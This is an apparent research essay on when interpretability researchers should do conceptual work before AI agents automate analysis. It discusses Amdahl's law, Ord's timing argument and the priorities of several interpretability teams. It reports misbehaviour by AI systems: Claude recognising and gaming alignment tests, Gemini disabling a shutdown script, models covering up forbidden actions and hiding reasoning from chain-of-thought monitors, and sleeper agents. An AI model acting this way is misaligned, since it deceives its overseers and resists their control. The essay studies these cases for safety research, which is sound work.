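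The test results suggest a gap between when AI systems can do routine research and when they can produce new concepts, because agents improve fastest where a program can check the answer, and companies can raise benchmark scores with that kind of work. Nobody has measured how long the gap is. Carlsmith worries that companies will automate research on AI capabilities first and solve the problem of evaluating fuzzier work with too little time left. Even a short gap could do harm, since much may happen in six months of very fast progress. For the same reason, a six-month pause at that point might do as much to get the concepts in time as moving every interpretability researcher to theory today.

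## What is gained by doing conceptual work early

If the late-concepts premise is true, and agents will trace circuits for years before they can propose a good ontology, people will have to supply the concepts in the meantime. To conclude that people should start now, the strategy's supporters also need premise 4, that conceptual work is worth more if people do it early. They can defend it by appealing to the order in which research has to happen, the effect of human understanding on what AI systems produce, or the chance of turning a vague problem into one that AI can work on.

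### Steps that have to wait for one another

Research is parallel if many people or agents can do it at once, and serial if each step has to wait for the one before. Labelling features is parallel, because two agents can label different features independently. Discovering feature absorption was serial, because nobody could notice it until somebody had trained SAEs on language models, and there was little reason to train them until researchers had described superposition.

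Serial steps limit how much AI can speed up a project. Suppose that a project takes ten years without AI, with three years of conceptual work followed by seven of routine analysis. If AI makes the routine part twenty times faster and the conceptual part no faster, the project takes

0.30 + 0.70 / 20 = 0.335

or 33.5 per cent of its old time. Infinitely fast agents could not get it below 30 per cent. If people have already done half of the conceptual work when the agents arrive, the time still to go is

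0.15 + 0.70 / 20 = 0.185

or 18.5 per cent.

By Amdahl's law in computer science, the speed of a whole system is a weighted harmonic mean of the speeds of its parts, an average that the slow parts dominate. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, the economist Benjamin Jones (2025) builds a general model of research around such averages. He cites estimates for hundreds of scientific and technological fields, in which the median field is close to the harmonic mean. He also notes that inverting the matrix for one large regression by hand would take him a lifetime and his computer does it in a minute, but economists' understanding has not advanced nearly as fast. The estimates are only indirect evidence about AI, since they come from differences in what people, not machines, contributed to research.

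Starting early doesn't reduce the total work, so the 18.5 per cent can be misleading. In the ten-year project, people spend 18 months on concepts before the agents arrive, and the rest of the project takes 22 months, for the same total of 40 months as before. The gain depends on what those people would otherwise have done. If they had spent the 18 months on routine analysis, they would have saved the agents only 27 days.

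The next table repeats the calculation for different assumptions about how much AI speeds up conceptual work. Routine analysis is twenty times faster in every row, and the last three columns show the months remaining when the agents arrive.

| Speed-up of conceptual work | No early work | 18 months of early conceptual work | 18 months of early routine analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.2 | 22.2 | 39.3 |
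| 3 times | 16.2 | 10.2 | 15.3 |
| 20 times | 6.0 | 5.1 | 5.1 |

Doing conceptual work early therefore has an advantage even if AI can help with it, as long as AI speeds up routine analysis more. The advantage disappears in the last row, where the two speed-ups are equal. The table may overstate the value of early routine analysis, since a new ontology could make the old labels worthless. But it also assumes that people can finish the conceptual work before the analysis starts, and several of the field's concepts came out of analysis.

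#### How long the chain is

Nate Soares uses a much longer chain in his 2022 *A note about differential technological development*. He imagines that making advanced AI safe takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 divide into five-year pieces that different people can do at the same time. The other 100 form four pieces of 25 years each, none of which can be shortened, so they would take 25 years whether four people or 4,000 worked on them.

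Soares was arguing against research that brings advanced AI closer. If such AI is 26 years away, losing two years is fatal in his model, even if the research that shortens the timeline also completes all 900 years of the parallel work. But his distinction between serial and parallel work resembles the strategy's division of labour. His clearest example of parallel work is a large number of people studying an artificial mind with good transparency tools, and his clearest example of serial work is finding the right concepts for thinking about minds. A commenter on *A note about differential technological development* adds that interpretability also has serial parts, such as working out the best way to interpret transformers.

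The 25-year figure is an assumption, which Soares defends with the history of mathematics and physics, where fields often developed around slightly wrong concepts until a new generation had learned those concepts and was still young enough to replace them. But interpretability has made a notable conceptual advance every year or two. If its missing concepts did take 25 years, starting early would not help anyone who needs them by 2028. The serial argument is strongest for chains of work that take a few years, which is too long to fit in after the agents arrive but short enough for people to finish if they start now.

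#### Whether more agents could help

One commenter objects that favouring serial work assumes whoever assigns researchers already knows where to send them. If that knowledge depends on the results of parallel work, the case for doing serial work first is weaker. This is a real difficulty in interpretability, where researchers discovered both superposition and absorption through inspection. Another commenter notes that all of Soares's examples come from mathematics or theory, while wars have shown that engineering can speed up greatly when more people join. The reply is that engineers can divide up the work only after somebody has invented the framework. If neurons are mostly legible, as Cammarata believes, interpretability may already have its framework, in which case much less serial work remains.

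A forum question, *How to parallelize inherently serial theory work*, asks whether researchers can get around the limit. One way is to make many independent attempts at once. If each two-year attempt has a 10 per cent chance of producing the right concept, there is a 65 per cent chance that at least one of ten succeeds, but the answer still takes two years.

AI agents may gain less from early conceptual work than people would, because their attempts are often alike. Iyer's *Does AI speed up research?* describes a model by Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty of METR that compares an agent to a robot picking apples. The robot takes all the apples up to a certain height, so a second robot of the same height finds none left to pick. As of March 2026, agents could improve on the best existing algorithms by about as much as a professional could in a week, but two runs of an agent did not produce two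 weeks' worth of improvement. The model is about optimising algorithms, where progress is easy to score. If it also holds for conceptual work, a thousand identical agents might get no further than one.

Faster agents, however, can speed up serial work if they can do each step. Jones discusses a scenario from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, in which millions of AI systems think at 10 to 100 times human speed. At 20 times human speed, a chain of reasoning that takes a person two years would take about five weeks. The serial argument makes the late-concepts premise more important if that premise is true, but provides no evidence for it.

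### Understanding that multiplies what AI produces

Some people in AI safety expect most of the useful work to happen at "crunch time", when AI systems can do much of the research themselves. On that view, what people do now contributes little. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel examines the assumption behind this view in *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research*. In the additive model, people do some of the research, AI does more, and the total matters. In the multiplicative model, people direct and judge AI systems much as a supervisor directs graduate students, so the amount of useful research depends on how well people understand the subject.

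Suppose people have 10 units of understanding and AI produces 90 units of research. If useful output is the sum of the two, one more unit of human understanding raises it from 100 to 101. If useful output is nine times human understanding, the same unit raises it from 90 to 99.

As AI improves, additional human research becomes relatively less important in the additive model but more valuable in the multiplicative one. If AI becomes ten times as productive, one more human unit still adds only 1 to the additive total, which is now 910, but it adds 90 in the multiplicative model. Gietelink Oldenziel calls both models highly simplified, but he thinks they imply very different courses of action. The multiplicative model favours working on ambitious ideas that the next generation of AI is unlikely to make obsolete.

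Real research probably has features of both. Finding a bug or labelling a feature correctly is useful whether or not the agent's supervisor understands the network, but an agent depends more on its supervisor when it has to decide what a failed ablation means. Agrawal and colleagues treat human judgement as indispensable for this kind of inference, in which a scientist tries to explain a surprising observation. In their model, improvements in AI raise scientific productivity more when more scientists are experts in using it. But expertise in using AI is different from understanding neural networks, so a researcher might increase an agent's useful output more by learning to run agents well than by studying theory.

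#### Mistaken understanding

AI can also multiply mistakes. A commenter on Gietelink Oldenziel's post suggests that language models multiply a user's competence, which can be negative. He finds them useful only for questions he can almost answer already, because he can then recognise the convincing wrong answers they usually give first. A researcher with a wrong theory could likewise collect a lot of AI-written support for it. For example, more automated labels for GPT-2 XL would probably have strengthened the belief that its neurons mix unrelated concepts.

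This weakens the multiplicative model as an argument for starting early. The model implies that people should understand the subject well by the time they have powerful agents to direct. If another year of evidence would improve their understanding, haste could do harm. The argument for starting early is that a person needs years to become a good judge of research, and a hundred colleagues can't do that learning for them. Another commenter asked whether current safety research therefore matters more for training researchers than for its results, and was told that both seem significant.

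#### How long people will supervise

A sceptical commenter on the post doubts that good supervisors will be a bottleneck for very long. This matters because time spent learning is only worthwhile if the researcher gets enough use from it afterwards. A researcher who spends a year on theory and then directs agents for five years gets ten times as much use from it as one who directs them for six months.

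But the bottleneck could end in two ways. AI systems might become better than people at choosing directions and judging results, in which case the human contribution would be small. Or people might give up supervising because they can't keep pace. Bowkis and colleagues say that steering a body of research and dividing resources between its directions are hard to supervise. Somebody has to judge whether each direction is worth pursuing and whether the research as a whole is broad enough. If agents take over that job and do it badly, few people may notice, and human understanding would still matter a great deal even though nobody was using it.

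The same reply suggests that researchers could work on scalable oversight instead of their own problem. Scalable oversight here includes formal verification, debate between AI systems, and monitoring a model's written reasoning and activations. Better oversight would let people use more powerful AI at the same risk, which would benefit every project.

If the gains do spread in this way, they are hard to match by working on a single project. Suppose ten projects each have 10 units of human understanding and a multiplier of nine. A researcher who adds one unit to one project gains 9. A researcher whose oversight method raises the multiplier to ten in every project gains 10 in each, or 100 in total. Even if the second researcher had only a one-in-five chance of success, the expected gain would be 20.

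Another participant questions whether anyone can identify such gains. People can say that a new method permits a stronger model "at the same risk" only if they can estimate that risk, and expert estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe range from almost zero to 99 per cent. The participant argues that a meaningful estimate needs the fundamental research that the oversight work was supposed to replace. The defender of oversight answers that the question is about one model in one deployment, where experts should disagree less, and that a safety team can compare two plans by asking which one worries it more.

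Interpretability researchers don't always have to choose between understanding and oversight, because monitoring activations relies on knowing what they represent. If absorption makes a monitor miss some kinds of deception, a better ontology would improve oversight for every project that uses the monitor. Conceptual work of this type has the wide benefits called for in the reply, though a theory of how one small network does arithmetic may have few of them.

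### Making a vague problem workable

Conceptual work can also help by changing which problems AI can work on. If researchers define the goal precisely enough for a program to score attempts, agents can take over the search for solutions. In a reply to Gietelink Oldenziel's post, one commenter recommends working on problems of this kind.

People had already turned bad behaviour into benchmarks, and the agents succeeded at training it out. This is evidence that turning a problem into a benchmark can be very productive. Chen and colleagues limit their conclusions to problems that public benchmarks or automated auditing tools can measure, and say the results may not carry over to open-ended research. No such benchmark measures whether an ontology is right.

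The model in Jones's paper gives an idea of how much a conversion could be worth. He considers a field in which machines account for a third of research spending, then assumes that AI becomes infinitely good at every task machines do. If people still perform a share ρ of the tasks they perform now, the rate of progress for the same budget rises by a factor of

1 / (⅔ · ρ)²

With ρ = 1, AI takes over none of people's tasks, and progress is only 2.25 times as fast even with infinitely capable machines. The factor rises to 4 if AI takes over a quarter of those tasks, 9 if it takes over half, and 225 if it takes over 90 per cent. No real field would reach these upper limits, but they suggest that once AI is good at routine analysis, making more of the remaining work suitable for AI would speed up progress far more than improving the analysis further.

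This also gives a fairly direct reason to act early. Agents that can search against a score are already available and cheap, but people can't use them on the problem until they have a good score for explanations. The serial argument, by comparison, depends on a forecast of what AI systems will be unable to do.

However, a conversion can go wrong, as when the standard SAE loss produced absorption. Agents would have optimised that loss faster and spread the fault more widely. Tests also become outdated. Chen and colleagues note that benchmark tasks become too easy for more capable models, so people have to adapt the benchmark to the model. A score devised in 2026 might need substantial revision by 2028.

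Others may do part of the conceptual work anyway. Carlsmith points out that the difficulty of evaluating AI output also holds back research on AI capabilities and many kinds of valuable automation, so he expects companies to work hard to solve it. A general method for judging vague work would make some hand-built scores unnecessary. It seems less likely to settle what counts as a complete explanation of a circuit, since there is little commercial demand for an answer.

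Researchers who do conceptual work early also risk studying the wrong models because the right ones don't exist yet. A commenter on Soares's note says that the filters in small, shallow networks trained on handwritten digits are not interpretable, while those in deep image networks such as Inception mostly are. A theorist who had only the small networks might have concluded that nothing inside them was worth scoring. Later researchers had better networks to study as well as better tools, and the same may be true of people who study language models in 2028.

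### Whether to wait for better knowledge

The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), calls this problem nearsightedness. People see a distant threat less clearly than a close one, so they are more likely to work on the wrong part of it. In his example, a researcher who spends a decade making self-improving AI safer may then learn that a different part of the problem mattered more, or that mainstream researchers would have done the work anyway. Ord thinks it quite plausible that specific research done far in advance has less than a tenth of the expected value it would have later.

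Ord also gives reasons to start some work early. Work that changes a movement's course is more valuable early because more of the later work benefits from the correction. Improving one's own skills or organisation early brings benefits for longer, and work such as recruiting increases the labour available later. Ord thinks that early work of these kinds could plausibly be ten times as valuable as later work. His last reason, of which he is least sure, is serial depth: some steps can't start until others are finished, as when builders have to complete one storey of a skyscraper before starting the next.

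Conceptual work in interpretability includes both changes of course and specific research. If a researcher shows that a flat list of directions is the wrong way to describe a network, agents can stop labelling millions of entries in such lists. That change of course is worth more the sooner it comes. But a detailed theory of one kind of feature is specific research, and it may turn out to be about the wrong feature. Under Ord's argument, the first kind of project would come early and much of the second would wait until later, even though both count as conceptual under the strategy.

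He allows some specific research to start early where it helps people choose a direction, for example by showing which part of a risk deserves attention. This would favour trying several ontologies on a small scale over committing heavily to one.

#### Thirty years or two

Ord was writing about a much longer period. He cited a survey of 174 experts whose median estimate was a 50 per cent chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040, and he assumed that most of the risk was 25 to 35 years away. Current forecasts often put the automation of AI research only a few years away, which changes the balance between the effects he described.

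Nearsightedness should matter less over a shorter period. If doing specific research 30 years early made it ten times less valuable, and that loss built up at a steady rate, research done two years early would lose about 14 per cent of its value. This estimate is rough and probably too low for interpretability, where the list of pressing problems has changed noticeably within a single year. Recruiting also has less time to produce results, since new researchers need training before they contribute much.

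Serial depth matters more. Ord doubted its importance partly because the business examples he knew of involved delays of a couple of years at most. A two-year delay would make little difference to a plan with 30 years left, but if only two or three years remain, a two-year chain of conceptual steps has to begin almost immediately.

Short forecasts also lead some people to expect that most alignment research will happen within a critical period of 6 to 12 months, once AI can do it. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a position paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, rejects this view, arguing that automated alignment research depends on institutional capacity and that structural barriers limit it more than a lack of intelligence does. If so, some researchers might achieve more by building organisations that can act on what the agents find than by doing conceptual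 work. Ord would also want people to build these organisations early.

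## What interpretability teams have their researchers do

Early work on building organisations competes with theory for researchers' time, and so does work on safety problems in current models. The interpretability teams at Anthropic and Google DeepMind both used to aim for a complete explanation of how a network works, but have since turned towards these safety problems.

### Urgent work at Anthropic

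Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to understand a model's whole mechanism by breaking it into interpretable components and describing how they interact. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team's priorities have shifted substantially over the past year. It now favours research likely to affect AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and new research that describes model cognition at different levels of abstraction.

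Lindsey begins by arguing that interpretability research is urgent. Developers often look for signs of trouble in a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. This works only if the important reasoning appears in the text. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If this continues, people will have to monitor models' activations directly, and someone has to develop and test the tools for that.

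Researchers also spend time on investigations. Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up doing things they weren't allowed to do. After such an incident, Anthropic wants to know what the model was "thinking" and what in its context led to its decision. Lindsey says his team has invested significantly in this work lately.

An earlier project by Lindsey's team gives an idea of what urgent interpretability involves. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, use it as their main example. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to zero. The model had become better at recognising tests and behaved well in order to pass them. Lindsey's team took a direction v that represents being tested and subtracted it from the model's activations:

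a′ = a − s · v

where s sets the strength. The rate rose to about 8 per cent, or 80 cases in every 1,000. Because the subtraction only partly removed the model's awareness of being tested, the rate without any awareness could have been higher still.

The project used the existing idea that a feature is a direction, so it needed no new ontology. But it changed what counted as evidence, because a score of zero no longer meant that the model was aligned. This change is conceptual work by the earlier test, and it came out of an urgent practical problem.

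Anthropic's team also keeps some basic science, on how models think and how they generalise from their training. Anthropic described a recent piece of work on methods in October 2026. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, reads out the concepts that a model represents at its intermediate layers. A Jacobian is a table of derivatives, which here measure how later parts of the network respond to small changes at the layer under study. The J-lens averages these tables over N token positions:

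J = (J₁ + J₂ + … + J_N) / N

At some positions the derivatives are very noisy, and they spoil the average. Kola Ayonrinde, working with Lindsey in Anthropic's fellowship programme, sorted the activations at each layer into clusters, fitted a Jacobian K to each cluster, and combined these with learned weights:

J = w₁K₁ + w₂K₂ + … + wₘKₘ

If a fifth of the positions fall into a cluster that produces mostly noise, the original lens gives that cluster a fifth of the weight, while the new one can give it almost none. On Anthropic's tests, the new lens more reliably revealed the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning. It is still a single linear map at each layer, so this was engineering within an accepted ontology, like the change from the standard SAE to TopK.

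Work on decomposition has also continued. In May 2026, Anthropic reported that a feature's connections to later parts of the model help predict whether the feature will steer behaviour. In June, it published a fellowship project on a new kind of sparse autoencoder.

### What disappointed the DeepMind team

At Google DeepMind, disappointment with earlier methods was a larger part of the reason. Nanda's team had spent much of 2024 on SAEs, hoping to turn any activation into something people could read. The team found architectures that lowered reconstruction error at a given sparsity, but couldn't say what the lower error allowed anyone to do. Six months after Anthropic's SAE study of October 2023, the DeepMind researchers had learned little about whether their hope was realistic.

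The researchers learned more once they tried SAEs on practical tasks. One task was to detect a property with a probe built from SAE entries. Probes that used only a few entries mostly did not cope better with data unlike their training data, although the researchers had predicted they would because people can see what such probes rely on. SAEs also did poorly at making a model forget something, and they were no better than simple steering at suppressing Sonnet 4.5's awareness of tests. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) lists an earlier progress update in which the team reported similar negative results and gave SAE research a lower priority.

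SAEs did help researchers find things they hadn't been looking for, such as a representation of whether a model knows facts about a particular person or thing. The team concluded that SAEs are powerful for open-ended discovery, but that a researcher who already knows what to study should build a dataset for it.

These results can support opposite decisions about staffing. Nanda and colleagues concluded that partial understanding is already useful and that complete understanding is still far out of reach. Someone who accepts premise 1 could reply that SAEs failed because a flat list of directions is the wrong ontology, and that more people should look for a better one. We can't tell from the failed probes which view is right, but they are evidence against working for months to improve a reconstruction score without knowing what a better score is good for.

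### Proxy tasks, simple methods and deadlines

The DeepMind team now ties each project to a "North Star", a goal that would bring the world closer to handling very capable AI safely, and to a proxy task that measures progress towards it on today's models. If the North Star is to find out whether a model is scheming, some researchers can train a hidden goal into a model while others try to discover it without being told what it is. The proxy task can also be to test a prediction that would disprove the researcher's hypothesis if it failed.

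A proxy task can be misleading. A lie detector that reacts only to statements such as "I should lie now" might do very well on a benchmark but miss strategic deception entirely. Nanda and colleagues therefore want researchers to keep asking how their task might differ from the real goal, and to replace the task when it does.

They also recommend trying the simplest methods first: prompting, steering, probes and reading the chain of thought. In one of their investigations, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro solved maths problems in a computer terminal. The researchers told it that the system would shut down before it had finished, and it sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even after they had asked it to allow the shutdown. They could see from its written reasoning that it was confused about which of two incompatible instructions took priority, although its behaviour had looked like resistance to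 human control. Once the prompt said that shutdown took absolute precedence, the model always complied, and the researchers ended the investigation without examining its activations.

Stopping there was sensible, but the method depends on the chain of thought reflecting what the model is doing. A year later, Lindsey worried that it might not. A team that always starts with the easiest method saves time now but may have few alternatives ready if the chain of thought stops being informative. Nanda and colleagues want new methods, provided researchers start from a well-chosen task and have found the standard methods insufficient.

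In an exploratory project, researchers may follow their curiosity for a fixed period. They should stop every few days to ask what they have found, and at the end they should show that their findings help with some proxy task. The team aims for a good sign within two weeks, and researchers who want to continue without one may extend the period once. Research on new architectures can have longer periods because results take longer.

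Lindsey's team works more loosely. According to Nanda and colleagues, it takes an interesting question, such as what a chatbot's "Assistant" persona is, and tries various experiments until it finds out what is going on. Lindsey finds objective tasks useful as a final check but not much help along the way. The DeepMind researchers consider his team unusually successful at this and think it has good reasons, which many of their readers don't have, to relax their rules.

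Nanda began *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk from the day after the announcement, with case studies that had influenced him. Case studies are good evidence that partial understanding can solve a problem, but much weaker evidence of how much a new ontology would be worth, because there can't be case studies of an ontology that doesn't exist yet.

### Whether anyone can plan a discovery

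A commenter on the DeepMind post objected to this way of choosing projects, arguing that it is nearly impossible to say in advance how the most important breakthroughs will be useful. The commenter said that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted what mechanics and evolution would do for the world, especially before they had the theories, and that considering only plans that might work within ten years would not have helped them.

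The authors had partly anticipated this. In an appendix, they allow that most of the value of basic science may come from a few great discoveries that nobody could have foreseen, and that strict time limits may prevent some of these. They disagree about how much weight to give this, but agree that some researchers should follow their curiosity. They expect that too many already do, because they enjoy it, so they think the *next* researcher should probably choose something more practical.

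Newton and Darwin are a biased sample, because we don't remember the people whose curiosity led nowhere. The DeepMind rules also require less foresight than the objection implies, since researchers on an exploratory project may choose the proxy task after they have had the idea. Darwin could have met that requirement. In 1862, after seeing an orchid with nectar at the bottom of a tube about a foot long, he predicted a moth with a tongue long enough to reach it, and naturalists later found one. But by then he had been working on his theory for more than twenty years, so his obstacle would have been the two-week deadline.

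About three years passed between the first description of superposition and the use of SAEs on language models. A researcher who had to show a practical benefit within a month might have dropped the idea in 2020. Nanda and colleagues named superposition as a topic that theorists could reasonably prioritise, because it had stayed relevant for years and across architectures. Cammarata now thinks the early evidence for superposition was misread, so it is less clear than it was in 2025 whether dropping the idea would have been a loss.

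The dispute stems from a disagreement about what safety requires. The commenter was worried that large parts of AI safety no longer try to solve the problem of misaligned AI, but later explained that this complaint was mostly about work other than DeepMind's. Another participant answered that most progress in the world comes from small improvements, and that not everyone believes people must understand intelligence from first principles to survive. A third agreed and expected such improvements to reduce risk substantially, but didn't know whether a massive paradigm shift would reduce it even more or only waste a lot of time. Anyone who thinks small improvements are enough will assign few people to concepts, even if AI takes a very long time to become good at conceptual work.

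One comment brings the two sides closer together by quoting Kuhn's remark that paradigms gain their status by being better than their competitors at solving a few problems that practitioners consider acute. On that view, proxy tasks can supply the problems for comparing rival ontologies. DeepMind's probe experiment was a test of this kind, and SAEs did badly.

### Teams that still want a full explanation

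Leo Gao of OpenAI defends the older goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), published within days of the DeepMind post. He compares the difference to two ways of finding a bug in a program. A programmer can print a few values at a time and guess, or use a debugger, which shows the program's state directly and exposes assumptions the programmer hadn't noticed making. He also argues that future AI may look very different from today's models, and that people who know why a safety method works are more likely to know when it will stop working.

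*Weight-sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits* (Gao et al., 2025) studies networks trained with most of their connections set to zero, and measures progress by the size of the circuits found in them. For each of a set of simple tasks, such as closing quotation marks in Python code, a program removes as much of the network as it can while the rest still performs the task to a fixed standard. It replaces each removed part's activation with that part's average. Circuit size is the number of connections left, averaged over the tasks. At a similar level of general ability, the circuits in sparse networks were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary ones. If an ordinary network needed 1,600 connections for a task, a sparse one might need 100, few enough for a patient person to read.

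This measure is stricter than reconstruction error because everything outside the circuit must be removed. But it doesn't answer DeepMind's question of what people can do with a smaller circuit that they couldn't do before. The sparse networks are also small. Gao and colleagues found it hard to keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero connections, and networks whose connections are mostly zero need far more computing power to reach a given level of ability. By DeepMind's standards, such artificial settings need an especially convincing link to a real safety problem.

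The division of labour in Gao's project is fairly close to the one in the strategy. People decided that a network should be readable by design and chose what counts as a small enough circuit, while software did the pruning. People then worked out by hand what the remaining neurons did, although an agent has since repeated part of that work. But Gao wants a full explanation for reasons that concern debugging and future models, and those reasons would hold even if AI could produce new concepts. He also doesn't seem to think that Cammarata has already supplied the explanation, since the observer thezvi quotes lists Gao among those who called the essay "fine".

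Researchers who decompose parameters also want a nearly complete explanation of the model. Shallow Review's *Reverse engineering*, an overview that names Bushnaq, Sharkey and their colleague Dan Braun, says that people who knew a model's full "circuit diagram" could predict what it will do in new situations, change its goals safely, and audit its alignment with high confidence. The overview classes this as research aimed at the worst case, where a partial explanation may leave out the mechanism that does the damage. Nanda, however, told Hindustan Times that even when people can understand some of what a neuron does, it will be hard to guarantee that the picture is complete. If he is right, parameter decomposition may not be able to handle the worst case either, however good its concepts are.

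Here too, people choose the requirements and an optimisation program finds the components. The split goes further at ARC, whose work most resembles the strategy. Its researchers work on the standard for explanations and leave even reading the explanations to algorithms. They justify this approach by pointing to the limits of sampling. The idea that their theory could make a hard problem easier to hand to AI came from a forum commenter, not from ARC.

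### Competition for the same people

Goodfire's staff have proposed rival ontologies, including curved features and Cammarata's clean neurons, while its agents already run many of the experiments. Thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that on 16 November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with Goodfire and three other outside assessors. Goodfire is lending OpenAI researchers who will use Goodfire's platform to analyse the internals of OpenAI's models, mainly to monitor and debug training runs. Apollo Research, another of the assessors, is sending a team of six for four months, or two person-years of skilled work.

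People who can explain why a training run has gone wrong are probably also good at noticing the kind of anomaly that leads to a new concept, so work like this employs people who might otherwise become theorists. The work could also help them, because OpenAI is offering assessors access, as each evaluation requires, to model checkpoints, training data and the researchers responsible for the work. Few theorists outside the large companies see such material. But the assessors' discoveries may not reach the rest of the field, since OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information from its reports, and Goodfire may face similar limits.

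The number of people each side employs is weaker evidence than the reasons the teams give. Anthropic and Google release new models every few months and have an interest in research that helps with the next one. Theorists have the opposite bias if, as Nanda and colleagues believe, researchers are drawn to whatever satisfies their curiosity. The teams' reasons are mostly about what people need to know about AI models and how soon, so a team could accept all of them and still have no opinion about when AI will produce new concepts.

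## The cost of assigning researchers wrongly

A team with urgent safety work may still be able to spare some people for theory, and has to decide how many. Interpretability has few researchers, so anyone who moves leaves a gap elsewhere.

### How many people there are to assign

In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, Neel Nanda gave an insider's rough impression that the interpretability field has "a couple of hundred people". A count from September 2025 gives a lower figure, an estimated 122 full-time staff at the ten organisations it lists under interpretability. Its compiler used web searches and an AI research tool to find 70 organisations that work on technical AI safety, then estimated each one's staff from its website, LinkedIn profiles and publications.

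That total could be too high or too low. The compiler put each organisation under a single heading, so the 122 include all 40 people listed for Anthropic but nobody from Google DeepMind or OpenAI. Some of the Anthropic staff probably work on other things. The count also misses many academics and Chinese groups. A member of one university centre on the list said the centre had about 18 technical researchers, not the 10 listed.

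Larger figures include people with a looser connection to the field. Lee and Arcuschin Moreno report in *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability* that a 2025 NeurIPS workshop attracted over 600 attendees. Many were presumably students or worked mainly on something else. Between 2019 and mid-2026, three leading machine-learning conferences accepted 657 papers that a language model classified, from their titles and abstracts, as interpretability for AI safety. Fewer than one in six of the safety papers from 2026 had an identifiable link to a safety organisation or funder, so most of their authors are people whom no safety organisation could reassign.

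Experienced researchers are scarcer than junior ones. Technical AI safety fellowships expect 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026, but organisations have trouble finding senior people to supervise them.

### Four ways to be wrong

If a hundred researchers move to conceptual work for a year and the strategy turns out to be mistaken, the damage depends on which of its premises was false.

#### AI systems produce the concepts early

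In this case, the hundred people have spent a year on something AI would have produced anyway, and the field lacks the monitors they would have built and the incident investigations they would have done.

Researchers wrongly assigned to concepts keep some of what they learned. The researchers who graded the agents' papers for Kirgis and colleagues had spent months on the same questions, which must have helped them see where the agents gave up too soon. Someone who has tried to find a better unit of analysis than the direction should likewise judge an AI system's proposal better.

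Such people may also learn the new concept faster. Nanda told 80,000 Hours about an experiment with AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess-playing system. Researchers used chess problems that AlphaZero could solve and grandmasters couldn't to teach the grandmasters a concept AlphaZero had developed. The grandmasters felt they had learned something. Nanda knows of no other case like it. The pupils included former world champions, so we can't tell how a novice would have done.

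Duplicate work can also expose mistakes. Barez and colleagues describe attempts to explain small networks trained on group operations, a family of algebraic problems that includes modular addition. One team proposed an explanation in 2023, a second argued in 2024 that it was incomplete and offered an alternative, and a third showed in 2025 that both were incomplete and gave a broader account. If the first explanation had come from an AI system, people already working on the problem would have been the most likely to find the gap.

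This error is fairly easy to reverse. Once somebody publishes a good concept, researchers will notice, and most could return to applied work within a few months. They would take longer to notice if a company found the concept and kept it to itself.

#### The field never needed new concepts

If existing concepts were good enough, the hundred people may spend much longer than a year searching for new ones, because a year without a discovery looks much the same whether a new concept is hard to find or doesn't exist.

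Barez and colleagues consider a version of this in which better training prevents the failures that researchers now have to look inside models to detect. Their example is the sleeper agent, a model that behaves badly only in response to a particular trigger and so passes ordinary tests. Researchers have detected this behaviour from activations without needing a new ontology.

The field may also put a lot of work into a concept it doesn't need. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that SAEs were a craze for most of 2024 and that the field focused on them too much. His team's public collection of SAEs for Gemma 2 took about 20 petabytes of storage and roughly as much computing power as training GPT-3. If Cammarata is right that most neurons are legible on their own, some of that work was unnecessary.

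A failed search for a better ontology leaves mainly a negative result. The failure is evidence that the existing ontology is adequate, but only if the search was serious and researchers compared the alternatives on the same task. People could return to applied work as quickly as in the previous case, but first somebody has to decide that the search has failed. Setting a date for that decision in advance would help.

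#### People cannot find the concepts in time

Human researchers may fail to develop the concepts even if the field needs them. The field will then have given up applied work that would have reduced risk without a full understanding, and people will have to make their decisions without the concepts.

More of the researchers' work stays useful in this case than if the concepts were unnecessary. A precise statement of the problem and a record of failed attempts could save AI systems a lot of searching, provided that people write up their failures, which they have little incentive to do. The work may also have useful by-products. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that some supporters of full understanding defend that goal by noting that the same ambition led to SAEs, which he agrees are useful. He doesn't share their view but finds it a reasonable reading of the evidence.

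SAEs have since proved useful in a contest in which Anthropic researchers trained a hidden goal into a language model and asked several teams to find it. One team with access to an SAE won so quickly that its member in New York had finished before the members on the Pacific coast started work.

Moving people back to applied work is no harder than before, but it can't recover a deadline that has passed.

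#### AI takes over routine analysis too soon

This error gives the field more results, but some of them are wrong. Barez and colleagues warn that an automated explainer with a systematic fault will repeat it in every feature it analyses. If it mislabels 2 per cent of 1.5 million features in the same way, the field has 30,000 wrong labels. Relabelling them is easy once somebody notices, but a company may already have released a model because of them. The errors may also grow through a feedback loop, even as scores improve, if developers use AI-written explanations to improve the models that write the next ones.

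The code and raw measurements survive, but people may lose the skill of analysis, and there are few senior researchers to reteach it. This is probably the slowest of these errors to reverse.

Barez and colleagues suggest having experts review a fixed share of the explanations, such as 5 per cent, without knowing which ones other checks have flagged or verified. This would keep some people in practice, but with 1.5 million explanations, they would have to review 75,000. At five minutes each, that would take 6,250 hours, or about three and a half years of one person's work. Reviewing a few hundred from each important type of feature would take far less time and still reveal a high error rate.

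### Neglecting concepts that come late

Suppose every researcher stays with applied work, but the field needs new concepts and AI systems don't produce them in time. Agents then describe thousands of networks in units that don't fit those networks. When people have to decide whether to release a dangerous model, the explanations they have may leave out the mechanism that matters.

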